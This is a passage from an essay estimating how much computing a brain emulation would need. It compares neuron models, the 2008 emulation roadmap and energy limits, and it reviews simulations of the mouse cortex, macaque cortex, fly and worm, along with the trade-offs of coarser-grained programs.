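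If the program does one multiplication and one addition with each of 10,000 parameters every millisecond, the model requires 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of what the deep network requires, but about twenty times what a Hodgkin-Huxley model does. The whole brain would require 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even this is probably too high, because most neurons are much simpler than a layer 5 pyramidal cell. The cerebellum's tiny granule cells make up more than half of the brain's neurons.

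| Model of the layer 5 cell | Per neuron (FLOP/s) | All 10^11 neurons | 16 billion cortical neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Leaky memory model, 10,000 parameters | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |

The thousandfold drop is a good reason not to treat the size of the first network that works as a measure of what the neuron computes. The detailed cell model that both networks were built to reproduce takes far more computing than either. Carlsmith very loosely estimates 10^13 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^24 FLOP/s for the brain. Nobody knows how faithful that model is to a living cell, so a network that matches it perfectly could still fail to match the brain.

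Predicting what a system will do can take more computing than the system itself can perform. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though nobody could use a hurricane as one. Similarly, in the neuron that detects collisions in locusts, complicated electrical events in the dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication, which a program could do directly in a few operations.

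Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether the cell's complexity is useful by training a living pyramidal neuron to do something a deep network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* offers a weaker hint that the complexity is useful. Its artificial neurons did well on tasks with long sequences of inputs when they had slowly fading memories, so this feature of real cells may be useful too.

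### Glia and chemistry

The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so giving each glial cell as much computing as a neuron would only double the total. A glial cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that it does less signalling.

But some glia do seem to take part in behaviour. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes keep track of whether the fish's actions are working, and help it switch to something else if they aren't. Astrocytes also touch large numbers of synapses and can respond to individual ones. Suppose a program had to adjust all 10^15 synapses for the state of the nearby astrocytes. The faster responses take about a tenth of a second, so ten updates a second should be enough, which would add 10^16 operations a second. That is large compared with 10^15 but still within Carlsmith's range.

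Chemical signals that drift through the tissue matter a great deal to behaviour and can change how a whole circuit responds. They take little computing to represent because they are slow and affect many cells at once. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of a neuropeptide, one class of these signals. Even if every neuron released a packet every three seconds, and each release took 1,000 operations to model, modelling them all would take only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Bostrom similarly argues that the balance of neurotransmitters is crucial but contains very little information compared with the pattern of synapses.

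Current flows continuously through electrical junctions between neurons, so a program may have to update them every millisecond. Each junction could then take as much computing as 1,000 chemical synapses that fire once a second. Electrical junctions are thought to be much rarer than chemical synapses, but unless they are about 1,000 times rarer, they would account for most of the computing.

Some estimates also include the chemistry inside each cell. Upinder Bhalla estimated in 2014 that the molecules in a neuron perform about 10^6 computations a second, which makes 10^17 a second for the brain. This again matches the computation needed to simulate Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Others have reached 10^21 by treating every protein or microtubule as a processor. It is hard to see why they should all count, since a molecule can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that leave the cell.

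Carlsmith's best guess is that none of these mechanisms would raise the total much. He admits he is partly deferring to neuroscientists, most of whom treat spikes and synapses as the main way the brain processes information, and that this view may partly reflect what their instruments can measure. De Schutter thought that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the brain is complex for good reasons. Two other experts drew the opposite conclusion from evolution, arguing that the first neurons probably did something very simple and that human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals.

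### The roadmap's figures

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives much higher figures than Carlsmith for programs that represent single neurons.

| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Spikes, neurons and synapses | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels and voltages throughout each cell | 10^22 |
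| Metabolism | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 |
| Protein complexes | The states of groups of proteins | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

The roadmap's spiking network needs 10 to 100,000 times as much computing as Carlsmith's range, although both represent spikes and synapses. The main reason is that the roadmap counts operations at every time step. Carlsmith also thinks the roadmap's figure of 10^18 operations a second contains a mistake, because 10^15 synapses, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second would make 10^19. At the level of electrophysiology, the roadmap uses 10,000 steps a second, which leaves 10^18 operations per step, or about 1,000 for every synapse.

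In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between the spiking network and metabolism. Those levels correspond to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, all above Carlsmith's range. But the attendees were interested in copying whole brains and were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Copying a particular person may also require detail that a machine with the same skills wouldn't need.

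The brain's energy use gives a reason to doubt that the highest figures reflect useful computation. By a result in physics known as Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to replace each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain. The real number is probably far lower, because the brain is much less efficient than this estimate assumes. A single spike in the cortex uses more than 10^10 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The brain breaks down at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of its fuel, ATP, each second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the work of one FLOP. That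 would reduce the upper limit to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

The argument assumes that computing must erase bits, but a computation can in principle avoid this if it keeps enough information to run backwards. Such machines are extremely hard to build, though, and the brain's warm, noisy parts seem badly suited to computing this way. Simulating a brain's chemistry can still take 10^25 FLOP/s or more, because a computer has to calculate every molecular interaction. But if the limit holds, nearly all of that arithmetic reproduces physics that a program with the same abilities wouldn't need.

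### Carlsmith's odds

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain's abilities if it ran the right program. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. For a program that imitates the brain's signalling fairly closely, his median estimate is also about 10^15. He thinks less than 10^13 might be enough if a program can replace whole groups of neurons. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher who interviewed more than 30 experts, and he warns that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

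Carlsmith's median of 10^15 is roughly what it would take to run an Izhikevich model for every neuron and one operation for every spike that reaches a synapse. That seems a fair central figure if dendrites do little more than add up their inputs. If they do more, the leaky memory model is a better guide than the deep network, and using it for cortical neurons would take about 3 × 10^17. That is 300 times his median but 3,000 times less than the 10^21 he considers unlikely to fall short.

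## What have neuron-level simulations needed in practice?

Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough only with the right program. One seemingly straightforward way to write it is to take a good model of a neuron, copy it for every neuron in the brain, connect the copies according to a wiring diagram, and run the network. Several groups have run networks of millions of neurons, so we can compare what their machines needed with the estimates on paper, and ask how closely the results resembled a brain.

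### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, one of the most detailed of the large-scale models. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), where Kuriyama and Akira work. Each neuron is modelled as a tree of several hundred compartments, and the program calculates the voltage and the flow of charged atoms in each compartment.

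The team used all of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 7.6 million processor cores, or nearly one core for each neuron. According to GeekWire (2025), Fugaku can do 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that speed, simulating one day of a mouse's life would take about a month. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project at the Allen Institute in Seattle, still finds this speed impressive, because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

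The team had no wiring diagram, because nobody has mapped a mouse cortex synapse by synapse. It used a database of cell types and an atlas of connections between brain regions, and had to fill in the individual connections by rule. The Allen Institute's announcement describes 86 connected regions in a resting state and doesn't mention a comparison with recordings from living mice. The simulated cortex can't learn, lacks the drifting chemical signals called neuromodulators, and receives only crude sensory input. Arkhipov warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

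He also told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. That is about 670 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex has. If the running time grew in proportion, simulating one second of the monkey's brain activity would take about six hours.

### Simpler neurons on graphics processors

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) use point neurons, which each have a single voltage and no dendrites. One of their test cases is a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision. It represents each area by a patch of one square millimetre and has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total.

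That is almost as many synapses as in the mouse cortex simulation, but the model ran on only 32 V100 graphics processors (GPUs) and took about 15 seconds for each simulated second. Golosio and colleagues checked that the model's spikes had the same statistics as in an earlier version of their program, which they had compared with a version for ordinary processors. These tests show that the programs agree with one another, but not whether the model behaves like a monkey's cortex. The simulated state is meant to match the resting activity of a lightly anaesthetised animal.

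Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 newer A100 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. This network has more than three times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but it isn't a model of any animal's brain. It has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, with 11,250 randomly chosen inputs to each neuron. Its purpose was to test how well the software handles large networks.

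### The machine's speed per neuron

We can compare these runs with the estimates on paper by multiplying the machine's speed by the seconds it took for each simulated second, then dividing by the number of neurons. For the mouse cortex this gives

4.4 × 10^17 × 32 / (9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second.

The V100's 10^14 FLOP/s is too high a figure for the macaque model, because it applies to a kind of matrix arithmetic that a network of spiking neurons mostly doesn't use. The chip's speed in ordinary arithmetic is about 10^13 FLOP/s.

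| | Mouse cortex | Macaque visual areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 9 × 10^6 | 4.1 × 10^6 |
| Synapses | 2.6 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^10 |
| Neuron model | Hundreds of compartments | One compartment |
| Machine's speed (FLOP/s) | 4.4 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Seconds per simulated second | Up to 32 | 15 |
| FLOP available per neuron per simulated second | 1.6 × 10^12 | 10^9 |
| Estimate on paper | 4 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^4 |

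The estimate for the mouse assumes that each neuron has 300 compartments and that each compartment needs as much computing as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. The estimate for the macaque assumes Izhikevich neurons with 6,000 synapses each, in which each synapse receives ten spikes a second and needs one operation per spike. The machines used had about 4,000 times the capacity estimated for the mouse and more than 10,000 times the capacity estimated for the macaque.

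A program rarely keeps all of a machine's arithmetic units busy, so these ratios don't prove that the paper estimates are too low. They do show that dividing the machine's speed by the number of neurons is a poor way to estimate how much arithmetic a neuron needs. The mouse figure is also within the range of other estimates for detailed models, which include the 2008 roadmap's 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron at the level of ion channels and Carlsmith's loose figure of 10^13 for a detailed pyramidal cell.

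### Memory and messages

Before a program can do its one addition for a spike, it has to look up which neuron the synapse belongs to, how strong it is and how long the signal takes to arrive. The lookup takes much longer than the addition. In the Leonardo run, the neurons fired about eight times a second and each GPU held 2.5 billion synapses, so each GPU had to process

2.5 × 10^9 × 8 = 2 × 10^10 arriving spikes per simulated second.

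An A100 can do roughly 10^13 additions a second, so the additions would take 0.002 seconds. If the record for each synapse takes 12 bytes, the GPU has to read 2.4 × 10^11 bytes from its memory. At about 1.6 × 10^12 bytes a second, that takes 0.15 seconds, 75 times as long as the additions. It probably takes longer in practice, because the GPU reaches its top reading speed only when it reads long unbroken stretches of memory.

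The records also have to fit in each GPU's memory. Each of these GPUs has 64 gigabytes, or about 25 bytes for each of 2.5 billion synapses, and everything else the program stores has to fit in the same space. Adding more synapses means adding more GPUs, even if the existing ones spend only a tiny part of their time on arithmetic.

More GPUs have to exchange more messages. With random wiring, a neuron in the Leonardo run had about 11 of its 11,250 connections on each of the 1,024 GPUs. Nearly every spike therefore had to reach every GPU, and the whole network produced 1.8 billion spikes per simulated second. Each GPU simulated 225,000 neurons but also had to keep a list of almost all the other 230 million to pass their spikes on to the right places.

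The GPUs also have to exchange spikes often, up to a thousand times per simulated second, because a spike can affect the next neuron within about a millisecond. At each exchange, all of them have to wait for the slowest. Golosio and colleagues say that communication between machines is the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. Detailed neurons need much more calculation between exchanges, so arithmetic makes up more of the work in a run like the one on Fugaku.

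There are ways to reduce both problems, but each has a drawback. Part of the lists can be stored in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger than the GPU's, but this slows the simulation. Putting neighbouring neurons on the same GPU should cut the number of messages, because many connections in a real brain reach only a few hundred micrometres and a limited fraction of neurons send fibres to distant areas. However, the arrangement has to be worked out for each model and each machine.

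Some programs regenerate connections from a random rule when they are needed instead of storing every synapse. The simulator GeNN does this for millions of neurons on a single GPU. The Digital Brain project has simulated up to 10^10 neurons on thousands of GPUs, also without storing information about each synapse. This may be fine for studying how large networks behave, but it wouldn't work for copying a particular brain, because nobody knows a short rule that would reproduce that brain's connections, and learning would change the strength of each synapse separately.

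### The plan for JUPITER

Golosio and colleagues calculate that JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, could hold a network of 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, with a separate record for each synapse. The network would have about as many neurons as the human cortex but less than a third as many synapses, based on their estimate that 3.5 × 10^13 synapses is about 10% of the cortex's total.

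The calculation is an extrapolation from smaller runs. To estimate the needs of a machine larger than they could use, Golosio and colleagues had four GPUs build only their own share of a much bigger network. This measures how much memory each GPU needs and how long construction takes, but not running speed, because the network never fires a spike. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the team had shown such a network could run on JUPITER, but the paper doesn't go that far. Nobody seems to have published a completed run of that size.

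ap Verlag's *JUPITER* (2026) gives the machine's speed as 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Divided among 2 × 10^10 neurons, that is 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s each, several hundred times the 7 × 10^4 estimated for a point neuron. It is also 1,000 times Carlsmith's median for the whole brain. Judged by arithmetic alone, JUPITER could run many brains of point neurons at once, but its memory would hold only one cortex, and that with fewer synapses than the real one.

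### A whole fly brain

Hardware no longer limits neuron-level simulations of small animals' brains. An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and researchers have mapped all of them. Simulating the neurons at 10^4 FLOP/s each takes 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and storing the synapses at 12 bytes each takes 600 megabytes, both of which a laptop can handle.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain from this map. They used simple spiking neurons and made connections with more synapses stronger. They used the chemical each neuron was predicted to release to decide whether its connections would excite or inhibit other neurons. When they activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and help start feeding. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, say that whole-brain fly models have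 successfully predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits for feeding and grooming.

The fly model is the best evidence that a wiring diagram and a simple neuron model are enough. It produced useful answers without any measurement of how strong individual synapses are. But the tests mostly concern paths from a particular sense to a particular action, where it may be enough to know which neurons connect and whether they excite or inhibit. The tests are much weaker evidence on whether the model could learn, or capture how hunger changes the fly's behavior. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still reported estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of the fly, so people in the field don't think existing models are full emulations.

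### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. The map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 electrical junctions. Decades later, the worm still has not been fully emulated, which suggests that emulation requires more than a wiring diagram.

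The map does not show the strength of each synapse. A later map, published in 2019, estimated strengths from the number of microscope slices each synapse spans, but a synapse's size is only indirect evidence of its effect. The original map also combined data from several worms, including a larva, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their connections.

Data on the neurons' properties are mostly missing too. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes, and many of the others send graded signals, so a modeller needs to know which ion channels each cell has and how they behave. Researchers have recorded directly from only a small subset of these channels, so OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, borrows many values from other species.

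Chemical signals that spread beyond the synapse don't appear in a wiring diagram. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched them with receptors in 461 pairs. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because some neurons influence each other without sharing a synapse.

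A modeller can try to estimate the missing values by adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings, but few recordings exist. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, each recorded for 16 minutes at less than two samples a second. Recordings alone can also fit several explanations. If two neurons always become active together when the worm turns, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or both may follow a third. Experiments that switch single neurons on and off, like Randi's, can distinguish between these possibilities.

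OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but signals go only from its neurons to its muscles, so it can't react to what its body encounters. A newer model, BAAIWorm, also sends sensory information back to the neurons, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards food. Neither comes close to the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning to associate smells with food or harm.

Sceptics therefore doubt that anyone can emulate a bigger brain when there is still no convincing digital worm. Some also point to the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain and fell short of several of its goals. State of Brain Emulation 2025 (2025), an essay by the leader of the 2025 report, replies that there was no computational model of a worm in 2005, and that scientists have since mapped insect brains and gathered much richer data. The claim about worm models is an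 overstatement, since the report mentions a 1991 model of the worm's movement.

The worm may also be unusually hard to simulate for its size, because few of its neurons spike and it relies heavily on chemical signals. A fly or mouse brain might be closer to the networks of spiking neurons that these programs simulate. But the maps of these larger brains also lack connection strengths, cell properties and neuromodulators. Electrical junctions are easy to miss because they are only about 2 nanometres wide, and the microscope images typically have a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres.

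### Missing data in larger brains

Even the wiring of mammalian brains is mostly unmapped. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2% of the brain. The largest piece of human brain is about the same size, and researchers have checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will approach $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the human brain down to $86 billion.

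Recording what the neurons do is harder, because the animal has to be alive. The best recordings in mice follow about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain, and are too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording from every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult. They propose learning how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity in small animals, where researchers can measure all three, and using the results to fill in the missing values for larger brains, though nobody knows yet how well this will work.

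The report concludes that data, rather than hardware or algorithms, are the main obstacle to better brain models. The simulations described here support this. A fly brain model runs on a laptop and a mouse cortex model runs on Fugaku, but nobody has all the measurements that either model needs.

### How much hardware would be enough?

The report and its web summary give very different hardware figures for a mouse brain. The full report gives 10^14 FLOP/s, along with 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, with estimates for both point neurons and five-compartment neurons. The web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the mouse and 10^19 for a human. The per-neuron figures don't explain the difference, since 70 million neurons at 4 million FLOP/s each need only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

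The claim that memory is the tighter limit depends on which of these figures is used. The four to seven GPUs that can hold a mouse brain in memory are easily fast enough for the lower figure. The higher figure takes 50 to 100 GPUs at 10^14 FLOP/s each, which makes arithmetic the tighter limit. Less precise arithmetic could change this again. JUPITER's 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits is a tenth of the web summary's figure for a human brain, but its theoretical speed at 8 bits is over 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than four times that figure.

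A more basic problem is that nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a central unresolved question. Emulating a human brain with 10^11 point neurons, at 7 × 10^4 FLOP/s each, would take 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the neurons were as detailed as those in the mouse cortex simulation, and the program used its hardware no more efficiently than that simulation did, it would take 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or about 160,000 machines like JUPITER.

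An emulated fly could help narrow that range. Researchers could start with a model that includes as much as they can measure, check it against living flies, and then remove one kind of detail at a time to see when its predictions get worse. If point neurons were good enough for the fly, that would be some evidence for the lower figure in humans, although a fly has no large pyramidal cells to test.

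## Why is a coarser emulation cheaper to run but harder to devise?

Neuron-level simulation takes a great deal of computing, and for mammals it also takes data that nobody has. But it would let a programmer copy a brain without knowing how it works. Moravec weighed this advantage against these requirements in *Ripples and Puddles* (April 2000, according to his *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT*).

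His figure of 10^14 assumes short routines that each do the work of a few hundred neurons. Representing every neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot", because this narrows the solution space, the set of programs that count as a success. It rules out global optimisations, which replace the method that a whole group of neurons uses instead of slightly reducing the computing each neuron needs. But it also makes a successful program easier to find. Given good neuron models and a wiring diagram, the programmer doesn't have to find an efficient way to detect edges or do any other job that takes about a hundred neurons.

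Moravec expected that emulating the brain at a grain coarser than the edge detector would take less computing but be harder to devise. Programs for whole faculties might run on the computers of 2000, as some AI researchers believed, but finding them might take lifetimes of work by geniuses. He also thought it possible that even the most efficient program would need many times the power and memory of a PC of the time, and that devising it would be beyond human ability.

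### Why the lowest running cost can't rise

Half of the argument is simple logic. Let N be the set of all programs that reproduce what every neuron in a brain does, E the set that reproduces the output of every group the size of an edge detector, and B the set that reproduces the brain's behaviour. A program in N gets every neuron right, including the output neurons of every group, so it is also in E. A program in E gets every group right, including those that control the muscles, so it is also in B. Therefore

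lowest cost in B ≤ lowest cost in E ≤ lowest cost in N.

The program in N that needs the least computation is also in E and B, so a coarser grain can lower the minimum but can't raise it. The set of acceptable programs grows again if a program only has to be as capable as a human, without having to behave like a particular person.

We can't tell from this logic how far the minimum amount of computing falls. Evolution built brains by modifying older ones, so a neuron-level program probably copies some machinery that no longer does anything useful, and a coarser program can leave it out. On the other hand, a job can be easy to describe and still take an enormous amount of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits whose two prime factors took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core to find. Brains don't seem to factor large numbers, but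 if neurons already do some jobs with close to the least computing possible, a coarser grain won't save much computing on those jobs.

The sets are nested only if the tolerance for each neuron is tight enough to keep edge detection accurate. In the earlier example of a cheek against dark hair, the edge detector subtracted a surround of 56 from a centre of 80 and got 24. A neuron-level program allowed a 1% error at each cell could compute 80.8 − 55.44 = 25.36, which is almost 6% too high. For a faint edge between brightnesses of 80 and 79, the correct response is only 0.375, and the same errors could shift it by 1.6. A program can therefore get every neuron nearly right and still miss edges.

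An estimate of what it takes to run an emulation also has to count memory. A program that stored the right answer for every possible patch of 100 pixels would do hardly any arithmetic, but it would have to store 2^100, or about 10^30, answers even if each pixel could only be black or white. Carlsmith excludes such look-up tables by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant.

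### The retina at two grains

Simulating the retina's 10^8 neurons with the Izhikevich model takes about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^12 FLOP/s in total, while replacing them with Moravec's edge and motion detectors takes 10^9 instructions a second.

| | Every neuron | Edge and motion detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 10^8 | 10^6 |
| Operations per unit per update | 10 | 100 |
| Updates per second | 1,000 | 10 |
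| Operations per second | 10^12 | 10^9 |

Replacing a hundred neurons with one detector cuts the computation only tenfold, because the detector is more complicated than a single model neuron. Updating less often, at ten images a second, cuts it by another factor of 100, to a thousandth of what the neuron-level emulation needs. At 100 images a second, the detectors would need a hundredth.

This comparison simplifies a lot. The Izhikevich model is for neurons that spike, but photoreceptors and many other cells in the retina don't spike. Their synapses release chemicals continuously, so a program may have to update all of the retina's billion synapses at every step. At one operation per synapse and 1,000 steps a second, that adds 10^12 operations a second. The two totals are also in different units, FLOPs and instructions.

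A bigger problem is that the two programs don't do the same job. If its neuron models were good enough, the neuron-level program would anticipate moving objects and respond to omitted flashes, but Moravec's detectors do neither. Part of the thousandfold difference therefore comes from Moravec's program doing less. A program that gives a machine useful sight might need about 10^11 operations a second, only about a tenth to a twentieth of the neuron-level figure.

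The artificial networks that predict ganglion cell firing don't represent every neuron, yet they need between 2 × 10^12 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a human retina, at least as much as the neuron-level program. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the nested sets only limit the minimum computation needed at each grain, and nobody has shown that these networks reach that minimum. If a neuron-level program could predict the same firing with 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, it would itself belong to the set of programs that predict ganglion cell firing, so the minimum for that set could be no higher. The researchers trained their networks on the ganglion cells' output, without a wiring diagram, and had no reason to minimize the arithmetic.

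### What gets harder

Moravec also claims that efficient programs get harder to find as the solution space expands. This claim needs qualification, because the larger space still contains the fine-grained solution. An accurate neuron-level simulation also meets every coarser requirement. If the budget for a retina is fixed at 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a coarser grain only increases the number of acceptable programs, so it can't make one harder to find.

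A coarser emulation can run with less computation, but the designer has to find a method that gives the same result in fewer steps, and this gets harder as the available computation shrinks. At ten images a second, 10^9 operations per second allows one operation per neuron per image, which isn't enough to simulate the neurons. The wiring diagram may contain clues to a suitable method, but copying the diagram won't produce one.

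The wiring diagram helps because it divides one large problem into many small ones. Suppose a program has ten parts, with ten possible designs for each. If the designer can compare each part with a piece of real brain, finding the right designs takes at most 10 × 10 = 100 tests. If the only test is whether the whole program behaves correctly, it could take up to 10^10 tests, one for each combination of designs. A designer who cares only about behaviour can still use recordings from neurons, but the recordings help less as the design departs from the brain, because fewer of its parts correspond to anything recorded.

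A program that needs less computing is also harder to check. Even an edge detector with nine pixels of eight bits each has 2^72 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years. A programmer can work out from the code how a short routine will handle untested inputs, but this is much harder for a large program.

For most of the brain, nobody knows what the right output would be. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that you have to know what a circuit is doing before you can tell which details matter, and that in most places we don't. Statistical measures of accuracy are a poor substitute. Stephen Baccus pointed out that they don't account for what a signal means, so they may not show how bad it is if a model misses a tiger in the bushes. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation without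 being able to say anything meaningful. Statistical measures can also make a model look worse than it is, since "hello" and "good day" sound different but have much the same use.

A neuron-level simulation needs checking too. A programmer can test each neuron model, but that won't reveal a signal missing from the wiring diagram, such as the neuropeptides that carry messages between unconnected neurons in the worm. Moravec thought that with good models and a diagram, the problems of AI would become "merely instrumentally- and computationally-daunting work". But the worm has only 302 neurons, and getting good models and a complete enough diagram of them still seems to be a hard scientific problem.

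### Copying a computer chip

Computers make useful test cases because we know how they work at every grain. For the V100 graphics processor, counting one operation per transistor per clock tick gave an estimate 200,000 times its actual speed. If simulating each transistor took one operation per tick, simulating one V100 in real time would therefore take 200,000 V100s.

The chip completes about 10^5 useful operations per tick, so it has about 200,000 transistors for each operation. Multiplying two numbers takes thousands of transistors, and many of the others store data, move it around or sit idle. A programmer has to simulate a whole group of transistors unless they know that the group multiplies, in which case they can replace it with one multiplication.

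The 6502 is a much simpler processor, used in home computers and game consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. Enthusiasts photographed one through a microscope, traced its roughly 3,500 transistors and their connections, and simulated them all. This method works even if nobody knows what a particular transistor is for, and Moravec saw the same advantage in simulating neurons.

This simulation needs 3.5 × 10^9 operations a second to run at the real chip's speed, assuming one operation per transistor per tick and a million ticks a second. The chip executes only about 300,000 instructions a second, because each takes several ticks. A programmer with the manual can write an emulator that reproduces each instruction directly. If each one takes 50 instructions on a modern computer, the emulator needs 1.5 × 10^7 instructions a second, less than 1/200 of the transistor-level figure. A version of a game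 rewritten from scratch might need even fewer. But if the programmer had to learn the rules by watching people play, the new version could go wrong on a level that nobody had reached.

Without the manual, someone would have to work out the instructions by studying the chip. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods from neuroscience on a simulated 6502 in which they could observe and change anything. For example, they removed transistors one at a time and found some whose removal stopped only one of three video games from working, even though no transistor is dedicated to a single game. According to Carlsmith, the methods revealed interesting structure but didn't meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. This is good evidence that a perfect wiring diagram and perfect recordings don't automatically lead to a program that needs less computing.

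The analogy also has a serious weakness, because engineers design chips to have scale separation and nobody has shown that the brain has it. A fine-grained count might therefore overstate the brain's computing by much less than it overstates the V100's.

### How many variables does a group of neurons need?

If a thousand neurons always vary together in a few ways, a program might track those few patterns instead of every neuron. Suppose each neuron's next level of activity is a weighted sum of the current activity of all 1,000. Updating the group then takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^6 multiplications. But suppose the weights are such that only ten combinations of the neurons' activity affect what happens next. The calculation then splits into two steps:

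combinations = V × current activity

next activity = U × combinations

Here V is a table of weights with ten rows and 1,000 columns, and U has 1,000 rows and ten columns. Doing both steps takes 20,000 multiplications. If the program doesn't have to compute each neuron's activity, it can multiply V by U once, in advance, to get a ten-by-ten table of weights. Each update of the ten combinations then takes only 100 multiplications, a ten-thousandth of the original million.

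Real neurons have thresholds, so this shortcut won't work exactly. But experiments suggest that cortical activity often follows a limited number of patterns. Wärnberg and Kumar estimated that about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. In a 2014 experiment, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of about 90 neurons in the motor cortex. This activity mostly varied in about ten ways. When the researchers changed how the neurons controlled the cursor, the monkeys adapted within hours if they could use the existing patterns, but did much worse if they needed new ones. The patterns therefore limited what the animals could do in the short term.

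In a later experiment by Emily Oby and colleagues (2019), however, monkeys did produce new patterns after several days of practice. A program with ten variables might match a monkey for an afternoon but fail to learn what the monkey learns by the following week.

The number of variables also depends on what the animal is doing, and most experiments use very simple tasks. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They ranked the neurons' response patterns by how much of the variation each explained, and found that the nth pattern explained an amount roughly proportional to 1/n. By that rule, the first ten of 2,800 patterns explain about a third of the variation, and the first hundred about three fifths. The remaining patterns may be important for telling similar images apart.

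Even when a few variables describe the activity well, it can be hard to find a rule that updates them with little computation. The factors of the number RSA-240, for example, take only about 800 bits to write down but are hard to compute. The experiments make it plausible that programs can replace groups of neurons in some parts of the cortex, but they don't show that a thousandfold reduction in computation is possible throughout the brain.

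### An optimising compiler for brains

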